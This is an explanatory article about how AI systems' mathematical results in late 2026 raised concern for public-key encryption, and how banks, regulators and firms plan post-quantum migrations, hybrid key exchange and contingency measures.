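# How regulators, banks and technology firms prepared for AI threats to encryption in late 2026

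## What public-key encryption protects, and what happened from October to December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met exchange secrets and check each other's identity over a network that strangers may be watching. Each party has a public key and a secret key, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. Online banking, web browsing, messaging and software updates all depend on this method. It is considered safe because cryptographers believe that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve.

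In the autumn of 2026, AI models began solving hundreds of hard mathematical problems. The published solutions worried cryptographers, although none broke the encryption that banks and browsers use. By 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, had told the US government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Logging in to a bank

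Most people see public-key cryptography only as a small padlock in the browser. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that data travels from a Wi-Fi network to an internet provider, across fibre-optic cables and through routers, and that criminals look for chances to intercept it on the way. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, guards against this by setting up an encrypted connection in the fraction of a second before a login page appears.

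The customer's phone and the bank's server need a shared secret key before they can scramble their messages with a fast cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to lock and unlock. They can't send the key across the network, since an eavesdropper would copy it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way round this in 1976. Both sides start from two public numbers, say 23 and 5. The phone picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The server picks 15 and by the same rule sends 19. The phone then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared key and never crossed the network. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 8 and 19 would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Anyone can do this by trial with numbers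 this small, but nobody has published a method that would finish in a useful time with numbers hundreds of digits long.

The phone also needs to check that it has agreed the shared key with the bank and not with a thief. The server therefore sends a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's web address to the bank's public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to check such claims, has signed the file. The server then signs part of the conversation with the matching secret key, and the phone checks that signature against the public key in the certificate. A thief can copy the certificate but can't produce the signature without the secret key.

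Signatures can protect the payment as well. The customer's banking app or card uses a secret key to compute a number, the digital signature, from the payment order. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the order, and the check fails if even one digit of the amount has changed. Banks have other safeguards and can often reverse a bad payment. In most cryptocurrencies the signature is the only safeguard, so anyone who can produce it can move the money.

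Outsiders could read private traffic if they broke key agreement. Breaking signatures would let them pose as a bank, authorise payments, or pass off malicious code as an update from a software maker.

### Why nobody can prove it safe

Most public-key cryptography in use in 2026 belonged to two families. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and the gap grows enormously with the size of the numbers. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, commonly a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits), and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the secret key.

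Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The secret key is a whole number k. The public key is the point that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Computing the public key from k is quick even when k has nearly 80 digits, but nobody has published a quick way to compute k from the public key. These keys are far shorter than RSA keys of the same strength, which is why phones, browsers and Bitcoin use them.

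In both cases, an efficient method could exist even though nobody has published one. The blogger benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, points out that mathematicians have proved essentially no problems to be easy to pose and difficult to solve in the sense cryptography needs. Cryptography relies on problems that nobody is known to have solved efficiently so far, and in principle somebody could find an algorithm tomorrow.

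Theorists haven't completed even the first step of such a proof, which is to show that P ≠ NP. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The factors of a number are easy to check, since anyone can multiply 53 by 61. If P equalled NP and somebody found a practical algorithm, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography could both be broken, and so could the newer systems meant to replace them. Nearly all theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but RSA could still be insecure in that case, because factoring might be one of the easy problems. This matters for the rumours that spread in late November, because a proof of P ≠ NP would neither break encryption nor show that it is secure.

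Cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks rather than on proof. Mathematicians have worked on factoring for decades and have made it faster, but it is still hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026), published on 9 September, before OpenAI's major release, called the assumptions behind encryption shaky and warned that AI-powered mathematics might break them. The record of failed attacks is decent evidence of what human mathematicians can find in decades of work, but weaker evidence of what AI would find.

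### A threat that needs no new machine

Until 2026 most planning for the end of RSA concerned quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough one could quickly factor big numbers and break elliptic-curve keys. Billions have gone into building that machine, but it still isn't here, according to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). Governments have nonetheless set deadlines, running to 2035, for switching to post-quantum cryptography. These public-key methods run on ordinary computers but use different mathematics, which should hold up against quantum ones. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

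Part of the quantum threat already exists, because an intelligence service can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it has the means. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". It doesn't matter for a password that the customer will change next year, but a medical record or a diplomatic cable may still be sensitive in fifteen years. Upgrading the encryption later can't protect copies that have already been taken.

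A mathematical discovery could do the same damage as a quantum computer with much less notice. Building a large enough quantum computer is a big engineering project with suppliers, budgets and published milestones, so outsiders can roughly estimate how far off it is. An algorithm can be written in a few pages and run on computers people already own, and the person who finds it may keep it secret. Deadlines based on quantum engineering don't indicate when such a discovery might happen.

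The first attacks might also go unnoticed, so a year without visible attacks is only weak evidence that nobody is able to carry one out. Roberts (2026), in *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, reports the argument that a thief who could break a cryptocurrency's signatures would be foolish to take everything at once, because that would destroy the value of what was stolen. The thief would make more money from a series of small thefts. The payments writer David Birch, in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), gives a 1917 example of hiding such an ability. British intelligence had read a German telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States, and wanted to show it to Washington without Berlin learning that its code was broken. The British therefore made it look as if the text had leaked from the Mexican telegraph company.

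Post-quantum cryptography also helps protect against a shortcut for factoring, because the shortcut would not necessarily work on lattice problems. But nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard either, and the four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November are relevant to the mathematics of those problems.

### The October papers

According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, on the code-sharing site GitHub on Tuesday 6 October 2026. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems that professional mathematicians had left open, so its success rate was roughly one in eleven.

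OpenAI's announcement of the same day, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, credits the results to an unreleased "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the company's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI had called the model behind that work "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", another of its models. It was a general model, and OpenAI mentioned no special training in cryptography.

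Each result took little effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the average at about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, and that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of those three hours at $100 to $1,000. At that price, access to the model limits who could use it to look for flaws in encryption far more than money does. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was working to release the model responsibly.

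Leech and colleagues also assessed the quality of the collection. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They rated at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which OpenAI had consulted on how to release the work, called it "an important event for mathematics" but declined to endorse individual results.

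*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including faster ways to multiply whole numbers and matrices. None of this work was cryptography, and Roberts reported that the documents described no new way to hack computers and would not bring code-breaking quantum computers any closer.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. His example was a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The familiar method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points, and the new one lowers the exponent on the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. Taken at face value, that saves less than one part in a trillion on a billion data points. The theorem matters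 because many people had thought no algorithm could beat n log n. To threaten RSA, a new algorithm would have to be fast on 617-digit numbers, so a proof that it outperforms existing methods only on vastly larger numbers would not help an attacker.

### Why cryptographers worried anyway

The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported the following week that the release had alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers. Roberts quotes an unnamed "prominent cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins" as saying, "We might lose public key cryptography."

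Their reasoning does not depend on any of the 372 results being about codes. Experts trust RSA and elliptic curves because decades of searching have turned up no shortcut for breaking them. On 6 October OpenAI showed that its model could find, in a few hours, results that experts had sought for decades. Roberts concludes that if a flaw exists, someone will eventually find it with such tools.

People disagree about whether a fast factoring algorithm exists. If it doesn't, no amount of mathematical talent will find one, and several hundred solved problems in other fields are weak evidence either way. Haseeb Qureshi of the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly meant to reassure people when he put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. That leaves a one-in-twenty chance of trouble, which is high for a system that carries the world's payments, and Qureshi himself wanted blockchains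 to prepare.

On 22 October, Birch looked for evidence that AI had made progress on the mathematics that protects real systems and found "some, but not yet where it matters most." The strongest evidence for concern came in July, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. For the smallest test version, the weakness reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it after the finding. It was still only a candidate, and no bank relied on it.

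Two records that AI coding agents helped set in September, for factoring RSA challenge numbers of 862 and then 896 bits, were less alarming than the headlines suggested. Birch notes that the agents used no new mathematics but adapted an existing algorithm to run on many graphics chips. By the usual formula for the best published method, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as breaking an 896-bit one. Birch thought the more pressing danger was in software. A startup called AISLE had used AI to find all twelve of the vulnerabilities fixed in the January release of OpenSSL, a library that secures a large share of internet traffic. Some of those bugs dated from 1998. Fixing such bugs takes a patch rather than the new algorithm that a flaw in the mathematics would require.

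On 22 October Birch wrote that RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, full AES and the post-quantum standards were all unbroken. He added that this covered only published work, and he found it conspicuous that OpenAI's list left out cryptography. His caution looks justified, because OpenAI and Anthropic later dated their undisclosed findings to "recent months", which may well include October.

### The rumours of late November

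On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had built it with Claude over about 41 days, according to Hutchison's *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This is Leslie Valiant's conjecture that the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, cannot be computed as efficiently as the determinant using additions and multiplications. The proofs drew attention because theorists had seen the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They show that the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, but not that it must grow exponentially.

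Rumours about P versus NP itself followed, mixed with rumours that AI companies were keeping secret ways to break encryption. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine. The VP ≠ VNP proofs pointed towards P ≠ NP, which would not weaken encryption.

There was more truth to the speculation about hidden discoveries. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), posted on 28 November, mentions the speculation and gives a reason to doubt it, but a week later the companies confirmed that they had unpublished findings. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early talk came from people mistaking a forecast by Aaronson for a leak. Aaronson had said that labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and had predicted that some new algorithms would break systems in use. Zvi also objects to the word "cracked", which went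 further than anything the companies had disclosed.

Some cryptographers stayed calm even after the news of early December. Ben-Sasson saw no immediate threat, though he would not dismiss Anthropic's work. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. HAWK is a fair example of this, since its flaw came out before anyone depended on the scheme, but the world already depends on RSA and elliptic curves.

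### Timeline to 5 December 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | Anthropic reports a weakness in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme; its designers later withdraw it. |
| September | AI coding agents help to factor RSA challenge numbers of 862 and 896 bits, without new mathematics. |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces that an internal model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. |
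| 6 October | OpenAI releases the October papers, 372 groups of results, none of which breaks encryption. |
| 9 October | Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications. |
| 12 October | Fortune publishes the Johns Hopkins expert's remark, "We might lose public key cryptography." |
| 22 October | Birch finds that nothing in widespread use has been broken. |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; the maintainers of Lean certify it the next day. |
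| 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI each release a proof that VP ≠ VNP. |
| Late November | Rumours spread about P versus NP and about cryptographic discoveries that AI companies are holding back. |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers. |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency advises an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. |
| 3 December | P versus NP is still open. |
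| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they reported the undisclosed weaknesses to the US government. |

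## How an organisation replaces its encryption

Replacing even one cryptographic algorithm can take decades. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST paper, describes two examples. AES became the standard successor to an older cipher, Triple DES, in 2001, but NIST did not fully disallow Triple DES until 2024. Researchers found in 2005 that SHA-1, a function that reduces a document to a short fingerprint before signing, was weaker than expected, and NIST plans to abandon it completely by the end of 2030. The migration to post-quantum cryptography is bigger than either because it replaces every public-key algorithm.

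The recommended procedure predates the AI findings of autumn 2026. In June the US budget office told federal agencies to migrate to post-quantum cryptography in order of priority and to build the work into their existing management of equipment and suppliers (White House, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). On 5 December the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended much the same steps and gave AI as a further reason to start (*Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare*, 2026).

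### From inventory to withdrawal

An organisation starts with a cryptographic inventory, a record of what cryptography it and its suppliers use, and where. For each system, the inventory lists the algorithms and key lengths used for key agreement, signatures and certificates. An entry for a bank's website might show elliptic curves for key agreement and a 2,048-bit RSA certificate, along with the company that hosts the site and the team that can change its settings. Scanning software can collect much of this from networks and program code, but it finds less inside a sealed device, so the bank has to ask the manufacturer.

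The security consultancy Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), recommends finding out where each TLS connection ends. A customer's connection often ends at a content delivery network, a company that runs servers close to customers, and a second connection carries the data on to the bank. The customer's browser may show a post-quantum connection while the second connection still uses the old encryption.

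The organisation then ranks its systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would give high priority to critical services, systems exposed to the internet, information that must stay secret for years, and technology that is hard to update. The order differs for encryption and signatures. Connections that carry long-lived secrets need new encryption early, because somebody may be recording them today to decrypt later. A bank would therefore upgrade the connections that carry mortgage files before those that carry a page of branch opening hours. For signatures, Latacora would start with the devices that are hardest to update, because anyone who can forge a signature can install a fake update on such a device for as long as it accepts the old algorithm.

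Few organisations write their own cryptographic software, so their timetables depend heavily on suppliers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises asking suppliers which standards a product will support, when the update will arrive, and whether installed equipment can take it. It makes sense to ask before buying, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) provides a sheet of such questions in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that in its advisory of 2 December the agency treated ease of replacement as no less important than strength, since systems bought now may keep the same cryptography for years.

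Testing comes next, and size often causes problems. An ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of roughly the same strength. A program that sets aside 512 bytes for a signature will reject the new one or crash. Testers also need to check live connections, because turning on a post-quantum option doesn't guarantee that it gets used. If the other side doesn't support it, both sides will use the old method without warning.

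Replacement then happens in stages. Operators add the new algorithm alongside the old one, usually on a few systems first, and count how many connections still need the old one. When the number is low enough, they switch off the old algorithm. Many delay this last step because administrators worry about locking out customers with old equipment. Barker and colleagues mention RC4, a flawed cipher that browsers kept supporting until an engineer, Andrei Popov, led a campaign against it.

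With signatures, the delay can cancel the benefit of replacing the algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) points out that identity checks are secure only once a system trusts no vulnerable keys. A phone that accepts both ML-DSA and a broken algorithm will accept a forgery made with the broken one.

Old records need separate treatment. Administrators can forbid new encryption with an outdated algorithm but still allow decryption, so staff can open archived files. Signed contracts are harder, because an old signature may stop being good evidence of who signed. The organisation might add a new signature or a trusted timestamp while the old signature is still reliable.

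### Certificates, security modules, terminals and firmware

A website can replace its own certificate in minutes, but replacing a certificate authority's root certificate takes much longer. Browsers and devices store the root in advance and use it to check all the certificates below it, and authorities often expect it to last decades. If a browser maker stopped accepting the root's signature algorithm, every certificate signed with it would fail. The authority therefore has to get a new root into browsers and devices, reissue certificates under it, and only then retire the old root. Devices that no longer receive updates will not get the new root.

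Banks keep their most valuable secret keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that make signatures internally. A payment system sends a payment order to the module and gets a signature back, and the secret key never leaves except as a protected backup to another module. This helps protect the keys from theft, but it means the bank can't simply install a new algorithm. It has to wait for the maker's update or buy new modules, then create new keys, obtain certificates for them and reconnect each application.

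Payment terminals share the limits of other embedded devices, which are small computers built for one job. These devices usually carry a minimal set of algorithms, fixed when the maker builds the software. Many can't load new ones later, partly because any change may require fresh certification. A terminal also has to work with the chip in every customer's card and with the systems of the bank that handles its payments. If a shop's terminal switched to new signature algorithms before the cards did, it would reject customers' cards.

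When a device starts, a small program in its firmware (built-in software) checks the signature on the rest of the software, using a public key that the manufacturer stored on the device. On many devices the program and key are permanent, which stops attackers from replacing them but also prevents updates. The signature algorithm therefore has to stay secure for the life of the device. If it fails earlier, the owner has to replace the hardware or accept the risk.

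For some old systems, an organisation can use a workaround that Barker and colleagues call a crypto gateway, a separate machine that sits in front of the system and handles its encryption. Nobody then has to change code whose programmers left long ago. The gateway can protect traffic passing through it, but it can't repair a signature check inside a device's start-up program.

### Cryptographic agility

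Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm, key or protocol without redesigning the system that uses it. Without it, a program's payment code might contain an instruction to sign with RSA, and programmers would have to find and rewrite every such line. In an agile program, the code calls a shared library to create the signature, and a settings file specifies which algorithm the library uses. An administrator can then change the algorithm for hundreds of programs by editing the settings, provided the programs have room for larger keys and signatures.

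Two computers that communicate also have to agree on a method. In TLS, the browser first sends a list of the key-agreement methods it supports, each identified by a number, and the server picks one it also supports. Engineers can add a method by giving it a new number. Old browsers ignore numbers they don't recognise, so a server can support the new method long before every browser does.

This flexibility makes a downgrade attack possible. Suppose a browser offers both a post-quantum method and an elliptic-curve one. An attacker on the network deletes the post-quantum method from the list before it reaches the server. The server receives only the old method and picks it, and the attacker records a conversation that is easier to break. TLS 1.3, the current version, guards against this by having the server sign a fingerprint of the opening messages as it received them. The browser compares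 this with what it sent and ends the connection if the two differ.

An attacker who can forge that signature can still hide the deletion, so adding strong options does not help much while both sides still accept weak ones. Removing old algorithms also leaves less code to go wrong. Barker and colleagues warn that each additional option gives attackers more to target, and they advise designers to remove unused ones. An agile system needs to be able to change algorithms, but it does not have to support all of them at once.

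Short-lived certificates speed up the change. If a bank's certificates last 90 days and it starts requesting ML-DSA certificates today, the last of its old ones will expire within three months. With ten-year certificates it would have to track down and revoke each one. But expiry dates don't stop an attacker who can forge the certificate authority's signature, because they can write any date into a fake certificate. The only remedy is for browsers and devices to reject the old algorithm.

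### Hybrid key exchange

Organisations that distrust the old mathematics but aren't yet sure of the new can use hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one. An attacker would have to break both to read the traffic. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in August 2026, about two months before OpenAI released its mathematical results.

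In the most common version, X25519MLKEM768, the browser sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte elliptic-curve value. The server uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a random secret and sends the 1,088-byte result back with its own 32-byte elliptic-curve value. Both sides can then work out two 32-byte secrets, one from each method. They join these into a 64-byte string and derive the session's encryption keys from it, so an attacker who has broken only one method is still missing half of the string.

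The browser's part of the exchange grows from 32 bytes to 1,216, nearly all of it because of ML-KEM. Keeping the elliptic curve adds less than 3% to the size of ML-KEM alone. Complexity is a bigger drawback, because engineers have to maintain and test two methods and may face another migration when regulators ban the old one. A faulty random-number generator can also undermine both methods if they share it. Hybrid signatures take more work to deploy than hybrid key exchange, because certificate authorities must certify two public keys and may have to set up a new root.

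IETF participants argued at length over whether TLS should also offer ML-KEM alone. Connolly (2026), who drafted the proposal, argued that some regulations demand a purely post-quantum method and that ML-KEM alone allows smaller keys, less computation and a simpler design. One participant in the *WG Last Call* (2026) discussion replied that the cryptographic risks outweighed any reasonable need. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the cryptographers Nadim Kobeissi, Tanja Lange and Daniel J. Bernstein also opposed publication. The objectors did not say that ML-KEM was broken, but they opposed removing a second layer of protection because a flaw found later would then expose every recorded conversation.

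The working group's chairs found no consensus in December 2025. In July 2026 they declared "rough consensus" in favour, with support from about seven in ten established participants and recognised experts. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, but they declined to release more detail. *Last Call* (2026), from the IETF's steering group, the IESG, then invited final comments until 13 August. The draft carries no recommendation from the IETF, whereas the IETF's registry marks X25519MLKEM768 as recommended.

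The case for hybrids looks stronger for most users. Dropping the elliptic curve saves only 32 of 1,216 bytes at the same ML-KEM strength, so simplicity and regulation are better reasons to do it than size. The NSA had previously advised against hybrids but allowed them in its December advisory, as Valsorda notes. A hybrid helps if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, or a bug in the new software. But the attacks in the lattice papers would need a quantum computer, and one able to run them against ML-KEM could presumably break the elliptic curve too.

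### Mosca's inequality

The longer an organisation's data must stay secret, the earlier it has to start replacing its encryption. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argued that systems with long-term secrets should migrate well before a large quantum computer exists. Under Mosca's rule, some of the data will be exposed if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the migration will take, and z is how many years remain until the encryption fails.

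Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the hospital needs 4 years to migrate, and its current encryption fails in 9 years. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 14, but anyone who kept an encrypted copy can read it from year 9. The record is therefore exposed for 10 + 4 − 9 = 5 years. If the hospital migrates in 1 year, the exposure falls to 10 + 1 − 9 = 2 years. Even an instant switch would leave 1 year of exposure, because a record sent today under the old encryption must stay secret until year 10.

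For signatures that only have to prove identity at the moment of use, x (how long data must stay secure) doesn't matter, because an attacker gains nothing by trying to forge one before the algorithm fails. These signatures are at risk only if y (the migration time) is greater than z (the time until the algorithm fails). In this example z is 9 years, so a 4-year migration would finish 5 years early. But if a device has unchangeable firmware and a 15-year life, its migration ends only when the owner throws it away, 6 years too late.

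All of this depends on an estimate of z. Specialists can roughly estimate it for quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery has no milestones to follow. The past rate of discovery is a poor guide because AI has changed how fast people can search. If somebody has already found a method and kept it secret, z is zero. Each type of cryptography also has its own z, so a good estimate for RSA would be little help with elliptic curves or lattices.

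Nobody has the data to estimate how likely the old encryption is to fail in a given year, but an invented figure of 2% can illustrate what a faster migration would achieve. At that rate, the chance of failure is about 8% during a 4-year migration and 2% during a 1-year one, so the faster migration removes three-quarters of the risk of forged signatures. It helps the hospital's records less. The last record sent under the old encryption is at risk for 14 years with a 4-year migration and 11 years with a 1-year one, and the chances of failure over those periods are about 25% and 20%. At any low, steady failure rate, a faster migration reduces the risk to signatures much more than the risk to long-lived secrets. To protect those secrets further, the hospital would have to send fewer of them over the old encryption during the migration.

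### If the encryption fails first

An organisation that can't estimate how long its current encryption will remain secure has to plan for it failing before the migration is finished. Barker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cryptographic algorithms rarely fail without warning. History supports this, but the weakness that AI found in HAWK makes a sudden failure easier to imagine. A contingency plan sets out what staff would do in the first hours and days after such a failure.

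The technical part of the plan covers emergency replacement. For every important system, it names the substitute algorithm, the person who can switch to it and the time this takes. Latacora asks whether an organisation would rather patch one thing or fifty, a good argument for sending traffic through a few well-managed points. The substitute has to be ready beforehand. In an article quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Quantum computing*, Mosca warned that without one, a system whose cryptography breaks "will crumble with no quick fixes". For example, if attackers can forge the signature on a software update, a device can't distinguish the emergency fix from malicious code, so the manufacturer must have installed a new verification key before the failure.

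Someone also needs the authority to switch off the old algorithm before every customer has the new one, even though some will lose access. The plan should specify what evidence would justify this, because acting on a rumour is also risky. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations already using the lattice-based standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change of keys was more likely to expose their data than the new results were.

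A bank may have to operate for days without trusting its digital signatures, so it needs manual procedures to fall back on as well as replacement software. Staff confirm large payments by phoning customers on numbers already on file, and branches check identity documents before handing out cash. This is far slower than normal processing, so the bank has to decide in advance which payments go first, such as wages and payments to hospital suppliers.

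The bank may also have to stop payments altogether, because a forged order carries a signature that passes every check and computers can't reliably tell it from a real one. The plan should specify who can halt which payments, and the bank's contracts and payment-system rules have to allow it. Reversing payments requires other evidence of what customers ordered, such as call records or copies of instructions on a separate system. Reversal also gets harder once the money has moved on to another bank or the recipient has withdrawn it.

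A bank needs to prepare its communications because criminals would probably send customers fake warnings, telling them to install an "urgent security update" or move their savings to a "safe account". Staff should have wording agreed in advance, and should keep contact details for suppliers, regulators and other banks somewhere they can get to without the affected systems. Customers need to know in advance which phone number or branch to use if they can't trust a message that appears to come from the bank.

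## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handled what their models found

How much warning an organisation gets before its encryption fails depends on who finds the flaw and whom they tell. In 2026 AI companies increasingly found the flaws, and they didn't handle them all the same way. In July Anthropic published details of the weakness Claude had found in HAWK, the candidate signature scheme, and of a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither finding affected any production system, so publication put nobody at risk. From November the companies were dealing with cryptography that people already used.

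### Google DeepMind and 1,024-bit RSA

In early November Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, which are half the length of those in common use. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, DeepMind's AI agents worked with human cryptographers and found ways to forge signatures made with these keys and to factor the keys using less computation than before. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

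Cryptographers had long expected 1,024-bit keys to be broken. US government standards have forbidden new signatures with them since the end of 2013, but some remain in use in devices that nobody updates and in email systems that use them to sign outgoing messages. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit key.

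Google's decision to go public looks fairly easy to defend. The announcement gave administrators a specific key length to look for in their inventories, and almost all software already supported a longer one. Attackers also learned which keys to target, but they could have guessed that from the key length alone. Owners of old devices with fixed keys fared worst because they can't switch to a longer key.

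### Mark Chen's instruction to OpenAI's researchers

On the evening of 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Staff were to keep any such work "need-to-know", according to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026). Chen's internal message reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and be worse than the flaws that force many websites to install emergency patches.

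OpenAI declined to comment, so the public evidence is one news outlet's account of an internal message. The words "need-to-know" suggest that a small group continued this work while everyone else had to leave it alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it seems likelier than a total ban. Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which would be hard to reconcile with such a ban. In October, Birch had already passed on reports that AI companies were discreetly checking whether their newest internal models could break important protocols. It is unclear whether Chen gave the instruction before or after OpenAI found the weaknesses that it reported to the government.

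The instruction makes sense as a precaution against accidents. OpenAI had produced most of the October papers by giving a general model a single prompt for each problem, so a researcher with no interest in cryptography might ask about prime numbers and receive a way to attack RSA. Having fewer people ask such questions reduces the number who could leak the answers. But the instruction bound only OpenAI's staff. If it also stopped the company's security tests, it would have reduced the chance that defenders learned of a flaw before attackers did.

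### Anthropic's lattice papers

Anthropic published its four lattice papers on the same evening. One presents a theoretical advance in how a quantum computer might attack the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it doesn't break either standard. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, at the sizes people use, the new attack would be far slower than known attacks, which are already far too slow to matter. Otto adds that the findings left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, though the company still counted them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

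Anthropic had given drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, so the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had an assessment ready when the papers came out. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, had announced itself only days earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) called the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than a 302-digit number of quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits.

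Anthropic told the group that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regarded the other three papers as meaningful evidence that a slower type of lattice cryptography, which gives attackers less structure to exploit, would resist quantum computers.

The group expected somebody to improve the new attack soon, but nobody yet knows whether the improvements will make it easier to break systems in use. Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result means for the standards. He also pointed out that the result bears on FN-DSA, another lattice-based signature scheme in NIST's programme. Trail of Bits may not be entirely impartial about AI companies' work, since The Information has reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy it. But Ryan's conclusion about the practical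 risk matches CIRG's, and the papers came from OpenAI's main competitor.

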